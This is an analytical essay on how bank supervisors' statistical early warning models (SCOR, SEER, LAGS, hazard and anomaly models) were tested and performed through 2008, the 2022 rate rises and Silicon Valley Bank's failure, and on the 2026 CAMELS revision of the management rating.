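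All four alternatives belonged to one family, and the models used only a handful of inputs. Newer methods such as random forests and neural networks, which look for complicated interactions among many inputs, might gain more from a richer set of data. If downgrades were scarce, they would still face the problem that made trait recognition fail.

### Biases in the tests

All of these tests look backwards, and historical records differ in several ways from what supervisors had in front of them at the time.

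The best understood problem is revised data. Suppose a bank files its June report in July. In August, examiners find bad loans and downgrade the bank, which then corrects the June report. Years later, an economist runs a model on the corrected report, and the model appears to predict the downgrade, but the bad loans are in the data only because the examiners found them.

Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, measured these corrections by comparing 25,514 year-end reports as first published with the same reports as of May 2000. Examinations led both troubled and highly rated banks to report larger losses. Downgrade models are meant to screen the highly rated ones.

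It is less clear how much the use of revised data inflates the models' accuracy. *Early warning models in real time* (2003) reports that revised figures fit examination ratings significantly better than the original ones do. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier version of that research as evidence that models fitted to revised data perform better, but Jagtiani and colleagues say it found no substantial effect on predictions of downgrades. Gilbert and colleagues had to use revised data for their downgrade model, whereas SEER's rating model was fitted to original reports, so the downgrade model's narrow lead may come partly from the revised data. Collier and colleagues reduced the problem by testing SCOR four to six months ahead, since banks mostly revise the report filed just before an examination.

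The timing of examinations also biases the results, because supervisors tend to examine troubled banks sooner and the SCOR test counted only the first examination after each Call Report. By 16 to 18 months after a report, most of the weak banks had already been examined and dropped out of the test. Examiners downgraded only 2.6 percent of the remaining banks, compared with 18.8 percent of the remaining banks that SCOR had flagged. SCOR was still seven times as accurate as chance over that period, but this figure describes an unusually healthy group of banks.

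The effect on the main four-to-six-month results could be upward or downward. If supervisors hurried to examine the flagged banks that worried them most, the share of flags that proved correct would be higher than for flagged banks in general. If they examined the worst ones within three months, those banks would be missing from the count and the share would be too low.

SCOR's designers also used old data to decide which ratios to include, so the test was not wholly independent of the design. This does not seem to have mattered much. Most of that work was over by 1999. From 1999 to 2002, SCOR flagged 15 percent of downgrades and 29 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 17 and 22 percent from 1993 to 1998.

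The most serious gap is that nobody recorded what supervisors already knew. The FDIC's case managers talk to banks, read correspondence and follow local news, and Collier and colleagues say they are often aware of a coming downgrade before it happens. SCOR still gets credit for these downgrades in the test. However, case managers who review flagged banks almost always find noticeable weaknesses, even when the bank keeps its rating, so some false alarms pointed to real problems.

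Supervisors would most like to know how many downgrades a model flags before anyone at the agency suspects trouble. That number must be lower than the total the model catches, possibly much lower, and it can't be calculated afterwards from examination ratings. An agency could measure it only by having case managers write down their own forecast for each bank before they see the model's.

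## Whether a model fitted to past trouble recognises new trouble

All early warning models assume that the ratios that looked bad before banks got into trouble in the past will look bad before banks get into trouble again. If banks begin to fail for a different reason, a model may rate the banks in most danger as the safest.

The assumption that new trouble will resemble past trouble has a fairly good record. *Are the Causes of Bank Distress Changing?* (King, Nuxoll and Yeager, 2005) reviews research from the 1970s and 1980s, which used bank data going back to 1948. Low profits, low capital, bad loans and a shortage of liquid assets predicted trouble in almost every study, although researchers measured them in different ways. Most of these banks got into trouble because borrowers did not repay them, which affects much the same ratios each time.

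### Old weights or late weights

Analysts can keep a model's weights fixed or recalculate them as new data arrive. Fixed weights gradually stop fitting the banks they are applied to. SEER's failure model ran this risk because its weights dated from 1991.

Refitting works only after the new kind of trouble has happened. Suppose banks take up a risky new type of loan this year. The loans may take two years to go bad, and examiners may take another year to lower the banks' ratings. Analysts need dozens of such cases to calculate a reliable weight, and by the time they have them, most of the harm is done.

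Analysts get labels sooner for models fitted to ratings, such as the FDIC's SCOR, than for models fitted to failures, because examiners can downgrade a bank long before it fails. But a model fitted to ratings can give weight to a new risk only after examiners have started lowering ratings because of it, so refitting the model will not help if examiners overlook the risk.

Supervisors can add a screen, by contrast, as soon as they suspect a danger, though screens only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. Supervisors also have no evidence about where to set the threshold or whether the risk matters.

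### Whether failing banks had changed by 2003

King and Yeager of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Nuxoll of the FDIC suspected that the supervisors' models had not kept up with changes in banking. Since 1990 Congress had let banks open branches across state lines and sell insurance and securities, and had shifted more of the cost of failures onto uninsured creditors. Banks had also found new sources of funding. Loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which had once lent mainly to savings institutions, grew from almost nothing to 3.5 percent of commercial banks' balance sheets in under ten years.

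King and colleagues compared banks that failed between 1984 and 1994 with banks that failed between 1995 and 2003. For each group, they averaged nine measures in each of the 12 quarters before failure and compared the results with the averages for banks that survived. The table shows five of the nine measures one quarter before failure, as percentages of total assets. The gaps are in percentage points.

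| Measure | Failed 1984–94 | Gap from survivors | Failed 1995–2003 | Gap from survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large certificates of deposit | 18.8% | +9.3 | 14.7% | +4.1 |
| Other real estate (mostly foreclosed) | 3.5% | +3.1 | 1.7% | +1.5 |
| Commercial real estate loans | 11.6% | +3.1 | 15.8% | −0.1 |
| Demand deposits | 14.9% | −4.8 | 12.7% | +0.7 |
| Fee income | 1.1% | +0.3 | 2.6% | +1.6 |

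SEER's failure model uses both large certificates of deposit and foreclosed property as inputs. In the later period, each separated failing banks from healthy ones only about half as well as it had earlier, so weights from the 1980s would have overstated their importance. Fee income had come to distinguish failing banks from healthy ones, but neither SEER nor SCOR used it.

This evidence is limited. Only 44 banks failed in the later period, and King and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few. All nine measures they present had changed, but they mention others that had not. Capital fell in much the same way before failure in both periods, and failing banks still held fewer mortgages and securities than healthy ones. Most importantly, a comparison of averages does not show how many of the 44 failures the old models would have missed. Supervisors had good reason to retest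 their models, but the comparison did not show that the models had stopped working.

### Warnings that start from a theory

King and colleagues wanted supervisors to look for the conditions that lead banks into trouble instead of waiting for the next round of failures. Economic theory suggests two such conditions, rapid growth and low capital. A bank that grows quickly has to find new borrowers, and other banks will have turned away many of those who apply. Owners with little of their own money left in a bank may make risky loans, because they keep the profits while the deposit insurance fund bears most of the losses.

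The St. Louis Fed built the Liquidity and Asset Growth Screen (LAGS) around the second idea. It projects each bank's composite rating three years ahead from recent trends in four things: growth in risky assets, funding from lenders who have little reason to care whether the bank is safe, capital, and the rating itself. Among banks rated 2 between 1998 and 2001, 47 percent of those in the worst 1 percent were downgraded or failed within three years, compared with 13 percent of those outside the worst tenth. The FDIC rebuilt its Growth Monitoring System along similar lines in 2000. Both systems still take their weights from past data, but theory guided the choice of inputs.

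The Federal Reserve's Economic Value Model, in use from 1998, needs no data on past bank failures. It estimates how much a bank would lose if interest rates suddenly rose by two percentage points. The model groups the bank's assets and debts by type and by how soon their interest rates can change, then assigns each group a percentage fall in value.

Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $9 million in capital. Interest rates rise, and its $40 million of mortgages lose 7 percent of their value, or $2.8 million. The rise also makes the bank's deposits cheaper, in effect, as long as depositors stay and accept the old low rates. If that is worth $1 million, the bank's capital falls in economic terms by $1.8 million, or a fifth. King and colleagues cite later research which found that the banks this model ranked as most exposed had the largest falls in income and capital when rates rose.

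### Models from the 1990s in the crisis of 2008

The financial crisis let the OCC test how well a statistical model worked years after it was fitted. In *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?*, Whalen (2010) applied five versions of the hazard model of downgrades, unchanged, to later years. The versions had been fitted to year-end figures for 1997, 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2002. The test again covered only small national banks rated 1 or 2.

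The table shows results for the oldest version, with supervisors reviewing the 500 banks it ranked as riskiest. The downgrades occurred in the two years that began three months after the date of the figures, so the last row covers April 2008 to March 2010.

| Date of figures | Banks downgraded | Share caught | False alarm rate | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | 71 of 1,620 (4%) | 70% | 29% | 10% |
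| End of 2004 | 66 of 1,533 (4%) | 58% | 31% | 8% |
| End of 2005 | 50 of 1,439 (3%) | 66% | 34% | 7% |
| End of 2007 | 282 of 1,283 (22%) | 65% | 32% | 36% |

The share of correct flags rose steeply in the crisis only because so many more banks were heading for a downgrade. The share of downgrades caught and the false alarm rate are better measures of how well the model still worked. Between the first row and the last, it caught a slightly smaller share of downgrades and raised slightly more false alarms, so the ten-year-old weights had lost only a little accuracy. But a list of 500 is generous. It included 39 percent of the banks in the last row, so a random list of that length would have caught 39 percent of the downgrades on average.

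Refitting the model to newer data helped only a little. On figures for the end of 2007, the version fitted to 2002 data caught 195 of the 282 downgrades, compared with 182 for the version fitted to 1997 data. On figures from two years earlier, the older version caught one more bank than the newer one. Whalen concluded that supervisors did not need to refit such models often.

The choice of ratios did not matter much either. The five versions used 20 different inputs between them. The 2000 version left out capital, yet it caught 194 of the 282. Weak banks tend to have bad loans, low profits and little capital together, so a model can leave out one of these measures and still identify most of the same banks.

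As in Whalen's earlier test, some of the false alarms were early warnings. By June 2010, 25 of the banks in the 2002 test had failed, and 16 of them had been on the oldest version's list. Examiners had downgraded only one of the 16 during the test period, so the other 15 counted as false alarms. So did 12 banks that examiners downgraded in the year after the period ended. Whalen estimates that correcting for these banks lowers the false alarm rate by about five percentage points, but this seems to be an error, since removing 27 false alarms from 450 lowers the rate by less than two points.

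This is the best evidence that early warning models lose accuracy slowly, but it comes from a familiar kind of crisis. Small banks suffered in 2008 mainly because borrowers stopped repaying, a problem that late loans, low profits and thin capital have always measured. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the same models would perform if losses had a different cause.

### Rising interest rates in 2022

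In 2022 the losses came from bonds that were in no danger of default. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because investors can buy new ones that pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth only about $80 per $100 if new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank gets its $100 back if it holds the bond for the full ten years, but it takes the loss if it has to sell early to repay depositors.

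American accounting rules allow a bank to keep such losses off its balance sheet. If the bank declares that it intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures, it can classify the bond as "held to maturity" and report the fall in its price only in the notes to its accounts. Bonds classified as "available for sale" appear on the balance sheet at their current price.

Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, used confidential ratings to find out when supervisors reacted. They measured each bank's exposure by how long its bonds had left to run and checked whether examiners had lowered its ratings for liquidity and for sensitivity to market risk. Before April 2022, examiners lowered the market risk rating of about 6 percent of the banks they examined, regardless of exposure. From then on, they lowered it for 16 percent of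 the most exposed fifth of banks and 8 percent of the least exposed fifth.

Examiners recognised the risk, but late. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and bond prices had already fallen because investors expected the increase. Most banks had disclosed large losses by the time examiners began to change their ratings. Examiners reacted first to losses on bonds available for sale. They did not lower banks' ratings significantly for losses on bonds held to maturity until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

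The examination timetable added further delay. An earlier version of the paper, Gopalan and Granja (2023), notes that supervisors examined about 750 banks a quarter, or some 15 percent of the total. At that pace they would need more than six quarters to reach every bank, so most of the ratings on file at the end of 2022 must have dated from before the summer.

Two other results matter more for early warning models. Banks with more exposure to interest rates were no more likely to have their composite rating lowered, even after April 2022. Gopalan and Granja also did not find that examiners marked banks down for relying on uninsured deposits (amounts above the FDIC's $250,000 limit), although some of their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. SCOR and SR-SABR are both fitted to composite ratings. If analysts had refitted such a model to the ratings given in 2022, they would probably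 have found little reason to add either risk.

Fitting the model to bank failures would not have helped, because there were hardly any. Three large banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed in the spring of 2023, but three cases are far too few to calculate weights from, and by then a warning would have come too late.

### When a sign of safety becomes a risk

In some models, the bonds at the centre of the trouble would have made a bank look safer. In the downgrade model that Gilbert and colleagues built, holding a larger share of assets in investment securities lowers a bank's estimated chance of a downgrade. The invented bank in good condition from the earlier example had 25 percent of its assets in securities and a 12 percent chance of a downgrade. If it held 55 percent in securities and nothing else changed, its score would fall by 0.45 and its chance of a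 downgrade would drop to about 5 percent. The model gives the same result whether the bonds mature in two months or twenty years.

Two versions of Whalen's model did measure exposure to interest rates. Each extra percentage point of long-dated loans or assets raised the estimated risk of a downgrade by about 2 percent. But each extra point of securities cut it by about 4 percent, so holding more long-dated bonds lowered a bank's estimated risk overall.

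These weights were reasonable for the data behind them. Bonds are usually safer than loans, and the commercial banks that failed in the late 1980s failed mostly because of loans. Losses from rising interest rates had ruined many savings and loan associations in the early 1980s, but they were not a common cause of trouble among the banks and in the years that analysts used to fit the models.

### What supervisors could see at Silicon Valley Bank

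Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021, including about $125 billion in securities. At the end of 2022, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured.

This failure can't be counted as a miss for any of the models described so far. The Federal Reserve retired SEER in 2005. Silicon Valley Bank was too large for the FDIC's review list, which covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and Whalen tested only banks with $1 billion or less. SR-SABR may have graded the bank, which was a state member bank, but nobody can tell whether that model caught the failure without knowing the grade.

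The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes one statistical warning. By June 2022, surveillance staff had put the bank's parent company on the watch list for holding companies because a model gave it a high probability of an adverse rating change. The review's wording suggests that the model was HC-SABR. Examiners lowered the bank's composite rating two months later, so the flag was correct by the usual standard. However, they cited poor governance and risk management as their reasons and did not mention interest rates.

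The same staff also used something like a screen. In a special report that June, three months after the first rate rise, they identified the institutions with the largest unrealised losses on securities and named Silicon Valley Bank's parent among them. They warned that such institutions might have to sell those securities at a loss if depositors left. No statistical model fitted to past failures could have incorporated the new risk so quickly.

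The table combines the inspector general's account with the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. The last three columns show the ratings in force after any change that month.

| Date | What supervisors knew or did | Composite | Liquidity | Market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Examiners note that deposits are concentrated and could leave quickly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| November 2021 | They find liquidity planning below standard | 2 | 1 | 2 |
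| June 2022 | Surveillance staff report large unrealised losses | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | Examiners lower the composite, management and liquidity ratings | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2022 | They find the bank's interest rate forecasts unreliable | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2022 | A memo reports that clients have withdrawn $49 billion during the year | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| February 2023 | Staff tell the Federal Reserve's governors that unrealised losses had reached 110 percent of capital by the previous autumn | 3 | 2 | 2 |

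*Supervising Failing Banks* gives the bank's rating before it failed as a 2, but the Federal Reserve's table shows the bank had been rated 3 for almost seven months. The rating for market risk, the component that covers interest rates, never changed. Staff proposed downgrading it to a 3 in November 2022 and planned to tell the bank early the next year, but the bank failed first.

Examiners seem to have shared the assumption built into the older models. In their August 2022 letter, they took comfort in the bank holding 64 percent of its assets in cash and bonds, with nearly all of the bonds backed by the government or its agencies. That was a good reason not to worry about defaults, but it did not protect the bank against higher interest rates.

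Before 2021, Silicon Valley Bank was in the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks, those with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. Supervisors there used the BETR system to decide how many hours to spend on the bank, although the Federal Reserve OIG found that BETR had been designed for institutions below $50 billion. Those hours fell between 2017 and 2019 while the bank was growing fast. When the pandemic began in 2020, the Federal Reserve concentrated on banks that lent to businesses such as restaurants and hotels. It classed Silicon Valley Bank as low risk and cancelled five targeted examinations. Supervisors were again looking for the trouble they expected, losses on loans, but the bank's trouble would come from its bonds and its depositors.

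Better indicators would not have prevented the supervisors' delay in deciding whether to lower the bank's ratings. The bank moved to the programme for large banks in 2021, and its new supervisory team took time to assemble. The team considered lowering the ratings that autumn but put off the decision, partly because colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only months before.

### A one-day run and a quarterly report

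On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. By the morning of 10 March they had asked for another $100 billion, bringing the total to about 85 percent of deposits, and California's regulator closed the bank.

Earlier runs were much slower. *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the run on Continental Illinois, which lost 30 percent of its funding in ten days, as the most severe on its list before 2022. Washington Mutual lost 10 percent of its deposits in the run of 2008. Correia and colleagues observe that bank closures almost never surprise supervisors, who have usually been preparing for them, but here supervisors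 had no time to prepare.

No quarterly report could have captured the run. The last Call Report before the run showed the bank's position on 31 December, and supervisors would have had usable results around the beginning of March. The next report was for 31 March, three weeks after the bank closed. Daily figures would have shown the withdrawals but given supervisors only hours to respond.

But quarterly reports could show the weaknesses that made a run likely, because the long-dated bonds and uninsured deposits had been building up for years. Gopalan and Granja calculated both kinds of exposure from ordinary Call Reports. There were also signs that developed over months. The bank's wholesale borrowing, which replaces deposits that have left, rose from $121 million early in 2022 to $18.4 billion by October, and its parent's share price fell by almost 30 percent after the parent reported its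 results that autumn. Monthly figures on deposits and borrowing might have shown the trend somewhat earlier, but they would have been most useful to supervisors who already regarded the bonds as a danger.

### Looking for unusual banks

One way to avoid choosing between old weights and late weights is to use a model that needs no outcome labels. An anomaly detector uses past data to define what a normal bank looks like, then flags the banks that differ most from their peers. Because it doesn't require examples of past failures, it can in principle detect a new kind.

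*Beyond CAMELS ratios* (Dixit, 2026) applies this idea to Call Reports from 2002 to 2025. Dixit, who heads financial risk management at the Federal Home Loan Bank of Cincinnati, tested the detector on 21 banks that failed between 2016 and 2025. It ranked 90 percent of them among the most unusual tenth of banks at least a year before they failed, and all of them among the most unusual 15 percent. A version trained only on data through 2018 flagged Silicon Valley Bank and the other banks that failed in 2023 in several quarters before they failed.

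The result for 2023 is out of sample. If the 90 percent figure comes from the same version of the detector, it is only partly out of sample, because the training data run to 2018 and overlap with the first three years of failures. The overlap matters less than it would for a probit or logit, because the detector is trained without labels showing which banks failed, but those banks' data still helped define what counted as normal.

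Hindsight can also enter through the detector's design. Someone who builds a detector after 2023 knows that long-dated bonds and uninsured deposits brought down three large banks, and can hardly avoid using that knowledge when choosing which figures to include and how to group the banks. Stopping the training data in 2018 therefore does not by itself make the 2023 result free of hindsight, which is how Dixit describes it.

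The detector was also tested on only 21 failures. It caught 19 of them, or 90 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent. Dixit left out five failures caused by fraud, which supervisors could not have excluded in advance. If the detector missed all five, it caught 19 of 26, or 73 percent. It also flagged a tenth of all banks, roughly 500 institutions, while only about two a year failed for the reasons it was tested on. If the aim was to predict failure, almost every flag would have been a false alarm.

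Cole and Gunther's seven-ratio probit placed 88 percent of the banks that failed in the late 1980s in the tenth it rated riskiest. The periods and tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but 90 percent is not obviously an improvement on a method from 1995. Catching failures with different causes using the same detector would be new.

Like the Federal Reserve's old Uniform Bank Surveillance Screen, the detector compares banks with their peers, so it can miss a risk that most of them share. Many banks had large losses on bonds in 2022, and a detector would have flagged only those with much larger losses than the rest. It can also flag a bank that is unusual for harmless reasons, such as serving an uncommon type of customer.

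Dixit's full design adds share prices, news and social media, which might reveal trouble faster than quarterly reports. The published detection rates cover only the part that uses Call Reports, so they don't show whether the added sources help. A stricter test of the whole system would be to fix its design now, record which banks it flags each quarter, and track what happens to them over the next several years.

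## What financial ratios leave out: false reports and poor management

Early warning models use the figures a bank reports without checking them. Dixit excluded failures caused by fraud from the anomaly detector's test, and a bank that lies in its Call Report can also go undetected by probit and logit models. Models also have trouble detecting problems at a bank that reports honestly but has careless managers whose mistakes have not yet caused losses.

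### Two frauds with excellent ratings

Collier and colleagues count BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone among "the more spectacular bank failures" of the years before 2003. SCOR gave both extremely good ratings because it uses only a bank's accounts, and theirs had substantially misstated their condition.

A dishonest bank can greatly lower its estimated risk by misreporting a few figures. The hypothetical bank in the FDIC's SCOR example has an estimated 41.8 percent chance of a downgrade on its true figures. If its managers reported the same late and nonaccrual loans as a typical bank rated 2, that estimate would fall to about 11 percent. If they also reported the typical bank's income, it would fall to about 5 percent, far below any threshold the FDIC has used. These changes alter only four of the 12 ratios, and managers who invent figures could just as easily copy those of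 a bank rated 1.

Refitting the model would not help much to detect false reports, because dishonest managers choose figures that resemble a healthy bank's. Some frauds probably leave traces, such as profits that are too high for the kind of lending the bank claims to do, and the FDIC has a separate fraud screen.

Examiners uncovered the false accounts at both banks, although Collier and colleagues note that the FDIC's supervision division does not regard examiners as a substitute for proper internal and external auditing. Two cases are too few to show how often examiners catch fraud or how long they usually take.

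### How examinations correct the Call Report

Fraud is rare, and most wrong figures in Call Reports have more ordinary causes. For example, a bank may have lent $2 million to a property developer who is making the payments only because the bank keeps lending more money to cover them. The Call Report shows a loan that is being repaid on time. An examiner who opens the file can see where the payments come from and tell the bank to move the loan to nonaccrual and set money aside for the loss. Once the bank corrects its report, SCOR counts the loan against it.

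Such corrections are routine, and Correia and colleagues found that they can be large at failing banks. According to Collier and colleagues, banks almost always revise the Call Report they filed just before an examination. The figures are therefore most reliable around the time of an examination, but supervisors most need a model a year or more later, when no outsider has recently checked the bank's assessment of its own loans. In September 2026, more banks became eligible for the 18-month examination cycle, which lengthens that unchecked period for any bank that moves to it.

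Even a perfectly accurate Call Report would leave out the loan classifications that examiners rely on. During an examination, they review the bank's loans and classify the doubtful ones by how likely the borrower is to repay. The grades for asset quality and capital both depend on how many loans are classified this way, but the figures do not exist until the examination is over. SCOR uses late payments as a substitute, although a borrower can be in serious trouble and still be paying on time.

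### The argument over forecasting management

CAEL, the FDIC's older system, left management out, but SCOR forecasts the management grade the same way it forecasts the others. Examiners had tended to give poor management grades to banks with low earnings, low reserves for loan losses, and many late or problem loans, so SCOR forecasts a poor grade for banks with those features.

Several financial analysts questioned whether a bank's management could be graded from its Call Report, since no ratio can measure internal controls or lending standards. Collier and colleagues replied that everything in a Call Report partly reflects the quality of the managers. For example, the number of borrowers who pay late depends on the local economy, but also on how carefully the bank chose them. They also argued that grades for asset quality and capital have the same limitation, because they depend on loan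 classifications that are also missing from the Call Report.

Their results partly support this. Between 1993 and 2002, SCOR forecast the management grade less accurately than some of the other components. But its management forecasts lost less accuracy at longer horizons than the others, and a forecast of a poor management grade also helped to signal a downgrade of the composite grade.

The main objection to relying on financial ratios is that they reflect bad management too late. If a bank stops checking borrowers' incomes, it will make more loans and earn more interest, and its ratios may well improve for a year or two before the new borrowers start to default. An examiner could notice the missing checks within weeks.

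Another reason SCOR can forecast management grades may be that they overlap with other components of the rating. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, has complained that the management grade historically reflected deficiencies that other components already captured. If examiners give managers a poor grade because the bank's loans have gone bad, a model that includes bad loans will predict the grade fairly well. But supervisors could have worked out that part of the grade from the accounts, and they need examiners to identify problems that have not reached the accounts yet.

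### Testing what examiners know about managers

Gilbert and colleagues' downgrade model comes close to isolating that part because it controls for the bank's capital, income and late loans. A management grade worse than the composite still significantly raised the risk of a downgrade in all six versions of the model. The same input at least doubled the risk in Whalen's hazard model.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because examiners also decide whether to downgrade the bank. An examiner who reads in the last report that managers are weak may be more willing to lower the composite rating, especially since the rules told examiners to give management special consideration. The input could therefore predict downgrades even at banks whose finances never got worse.

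*Bank Loan Underwriting Practices* (O'Keefe, Olin and Richardson, 2003), an FDIC study, partly gets around this problem by using a questionnaire that, starting in 1995, FDIC examiners filled in at the end of each examination. Examiners rated how risky the bank's lending practices were and recorded how often it did risky things, such as lending outside its own area, ignoring its written policies, or renewing loans without making the borrower pay back any of the principal. The study covers 6,937 questionnaires from August 1995 to December 2002.

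O'Keefe and colleagues first tested whether the answers helped predict the bank's next ratings. They compared four versions of a model similar to SCOR.

| SCOR's ratios and growth in state incomes | Questionnaire | Previous ratings | How closely forecasts matched later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Least closely |
| Yes | Yes | No | More closely |
| Yes | No | Yes | Most closely |
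| Yes | Yes | Yes | About the same as without the questionnaire |

The questionnaire improved forecasts based on ratios alone, including in out-of-sample tests. It added little once the model also included ratings from the same examination, probably because examiners had already considered the bank's lending practices when they set those ratings. All four versions explained the management grade less well than the composite or asset quality grade.

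The second test is more informative because its outcome was a figure that banks report themselves, the share of assets made up of late loans, nonaccrual loans and repossessed property. This figure tended to rise after examiners judged a bank's lending practices to be high-risk, even when O'Keefe and colleagues allowed for the bank's existing bad loans, its other ratios and its previous ratings. Examiners have some influence over this outcome too, since they make banks admit to bad loans, but the result is much harder to explain as one examiner agreeing with another.

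O'Keefe and colleagues did not test these forecasts of bad loans out of sample, and the data come from calm years. The questionnaire would also be hard to use for monitoring between examinations. The FDIC generally alternates examinations with state agencies, so it had new answers for each bank only about once every two or three years. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that the answers would make SCOR more accurate but were most useful for diagnosing why a bank was in trouble.

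### The 2026 revision of CAMELS

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed reducing the influence of the management rating on the composite rating. The agencies had analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management seemed to influence the composite more than any other component did, particularly in recent years (Federal Register, 2026). The table compares the system in force since 1997 with the proposal.

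| | Since 1997 | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Role of management in the composite | Examiners give it "special consideration" | No special consideration |
| Factors in the management grade | Include succession planning and how managers respond to auditors and supervisors | Omits both |
| Management grade of 3 or worse for weak risk management | Does not require material financial risk | Generally requires material financial risk |
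| Composite of 4 or worse | Weak risk management can contribute without visible financial damage | Weak risk management is not enough alone without financial deterioration or material financial risk |
| Factors that are not on the official list | Examiners may consider them | Only in exceptional circumstances or as business practices change, with written reasons |

The proposal made exceptions to the material financial risk requirement. Examiners could still give management a 3 if the bank's financial reporting was unreliable, if it had failed to safeguard its assets, or if it had significantly broken the law. They could therefore give a poor management grade to a bank caught filing false Call Reports, even if they could not yet show how much money was at risk.

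The FFIEC says the final version of 4 December 2026 focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile, as the proposal aimed to do. Its announcement does not include the final wording for the management component, which may differ from the May version.

The FFIEC can only recommend the new system, and each agency has to adopt it separately. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly and that its examiners will use the old system until it adopts a new one. The FFIEC's announcement does not name any agency that had already adopted the revision, so the Federal Reserve and the FDIC may also still have to adopt it.

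### Whether management should count for less

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and chair of the FFIEC, led the revision. She told Congress that ratings should reflect a bank's overall soundness rather than "isolated or process-driven deficiencies", according to Starling Insights. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, wanted to move the emphasis "away from a bank's process for managing risks" and towards what materially affects its finances.

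Supporters have a reasonable case. A downgrade can restrict a bank's expansion, and the FFIEC's notice cites research showing that downgraded banks increase their lending more slowly. If a bank's only problem was paperwork, borrowers lose out for no good reason. The notice also argues that too much attention to process may have kept serious financial risks out of the ratings. The American Bankers Association supported the proposal but wanted ratings to be even more objective and predictable, the ABA Banking Journal reports. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that some in the industry suggested dropping the management grade altogether.

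The critics think the change removes an early warning. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that regulators would miss clear signs of future problems if they paid less attention to management. Rossi is a professor at the University of Maryland and a former chief risk officer in Citigroup's consumer lending group. Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren also objected, warning that the proposal could "invite more bank failures" (Starling Insights, *US Senators Push Back Against CAMELS Reforms*, 2026).

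Both sides could cite Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners lowered its management grade in August 2022, almost seven months before it failed, but never changed its grade for market risk. Critics could say that the management grade was the earlier warning. Supporters could reply that examiners should have been writing about the bank's bonds instead of its governance.

Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, proposes keeping the management grade and measuring it better. Regulators would work with banks and others to agree on what counts as evidence of good or bad management, and illustrate it with metrics. An earlier American Banker opinion piece, *When it comes to CAMELS, M should stand for modernization*, accepts that the grade can do a bank serious harm without due process, but calls management quality a leading indicator of whether a bank is resilient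 or fragile. The FDIC's questionnaire shows that Scott's approach is at least feasible for lending. Examiners had answered specific questions, so O'Keefe and colleagues could compare the answers with which banks later had more bad loans.

Those results support the critics on lending. They don't cover succession planning or how promptly managers respond to auditors, and supporters may be right that examiners gave such things too much weight. The proposal also left more room for early action on lending than its critics suggest. Under its definition of asset quality, examiners could give a 3 for inadequate lending practices even if the loans were still performing well. That would lower only one component, though, and a composite of 3 would still generally require poor financial performance or material financial risk.

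The effect of the revision therefore depends heavily on what "material financial risk" means. If it includes likely future losses, examiners can still act on weak controls early, but if examiners must show damage in the accounts, downgrades will come only after the ratios have worsened. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned the FFIEC that the term was ambiguous.

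The FFIEC concedes in its notice that the revision might make ratings less informative, though it considers this unlikely. It cites Correia and colleagues as evidence that the existing ratings predict failure better than balance sheet figures alone. The ratings did so only for failures within a year. At longer horizons the balance sheet figures predicted failure better, so the research does not show that the existing ratings gave good early warnings.

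### When a downgrade changes its meaning

Analysts fit SCOR and SR-SABR to examiners' decisions, so changing the criteria for a 3 rating also changes the event the models predict. Suppose a bank has healthy ratios but weak internal controls, and examiners cannot show that the weakness creates material financial risk. They might have downgraded the bank under the old system, which would make its outcome label 1 (downgrade), but under the proposed system it would probably keep its 2 and be labeled 0 (no downgrade).

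This could make a model look more accurate without improving it. In SCOR's tests between 1993 and 2002, examiners downgraded about 28 of every 1,000 banks, and SCOR caught four or five of those, or 16 percent. Suppose examiners downgraded ten of the 28 for management weaknesses that had not affected the ratios, and SCOR missed all ten. Under the new definition those ten would keep their ratings, leaving 18 downgrades. SCOR would catch the same four or five, but they would now be 25 percent of the downgrades, even though the ten badly managed banks would be just as risky as before.

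The last revision changed ratings in the opposite direction, by putting more emphasis on risk management from 1997. In yearly figures from Collier and colleagues, examiners downgraded 1.9 percent of the banks tested on Call Reports from 1993 to 1996, and 3.7 percent of those tested on reports from 1997 to 2002. The share of downgrades that SCOR caught fell from 18 to 15 percent. More downgrades for weak management would produce this pattern, although other things were changing too. The 2001 recession cannot be the main explanation, because most of the increase in downgrades came before it.

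A model fitted to downgrades from before the rating revision would probably overestimate the number after it. SCOR would adjust fairly quickly because the FDIC refits it every quarter to the past year's ratings, but for most of the first year those ratings would be a mixture of old and new. The mixture would last longer if the agencies adopted the revision at different times, since a national bank and a state bank with the same weakness could then get different ratings.

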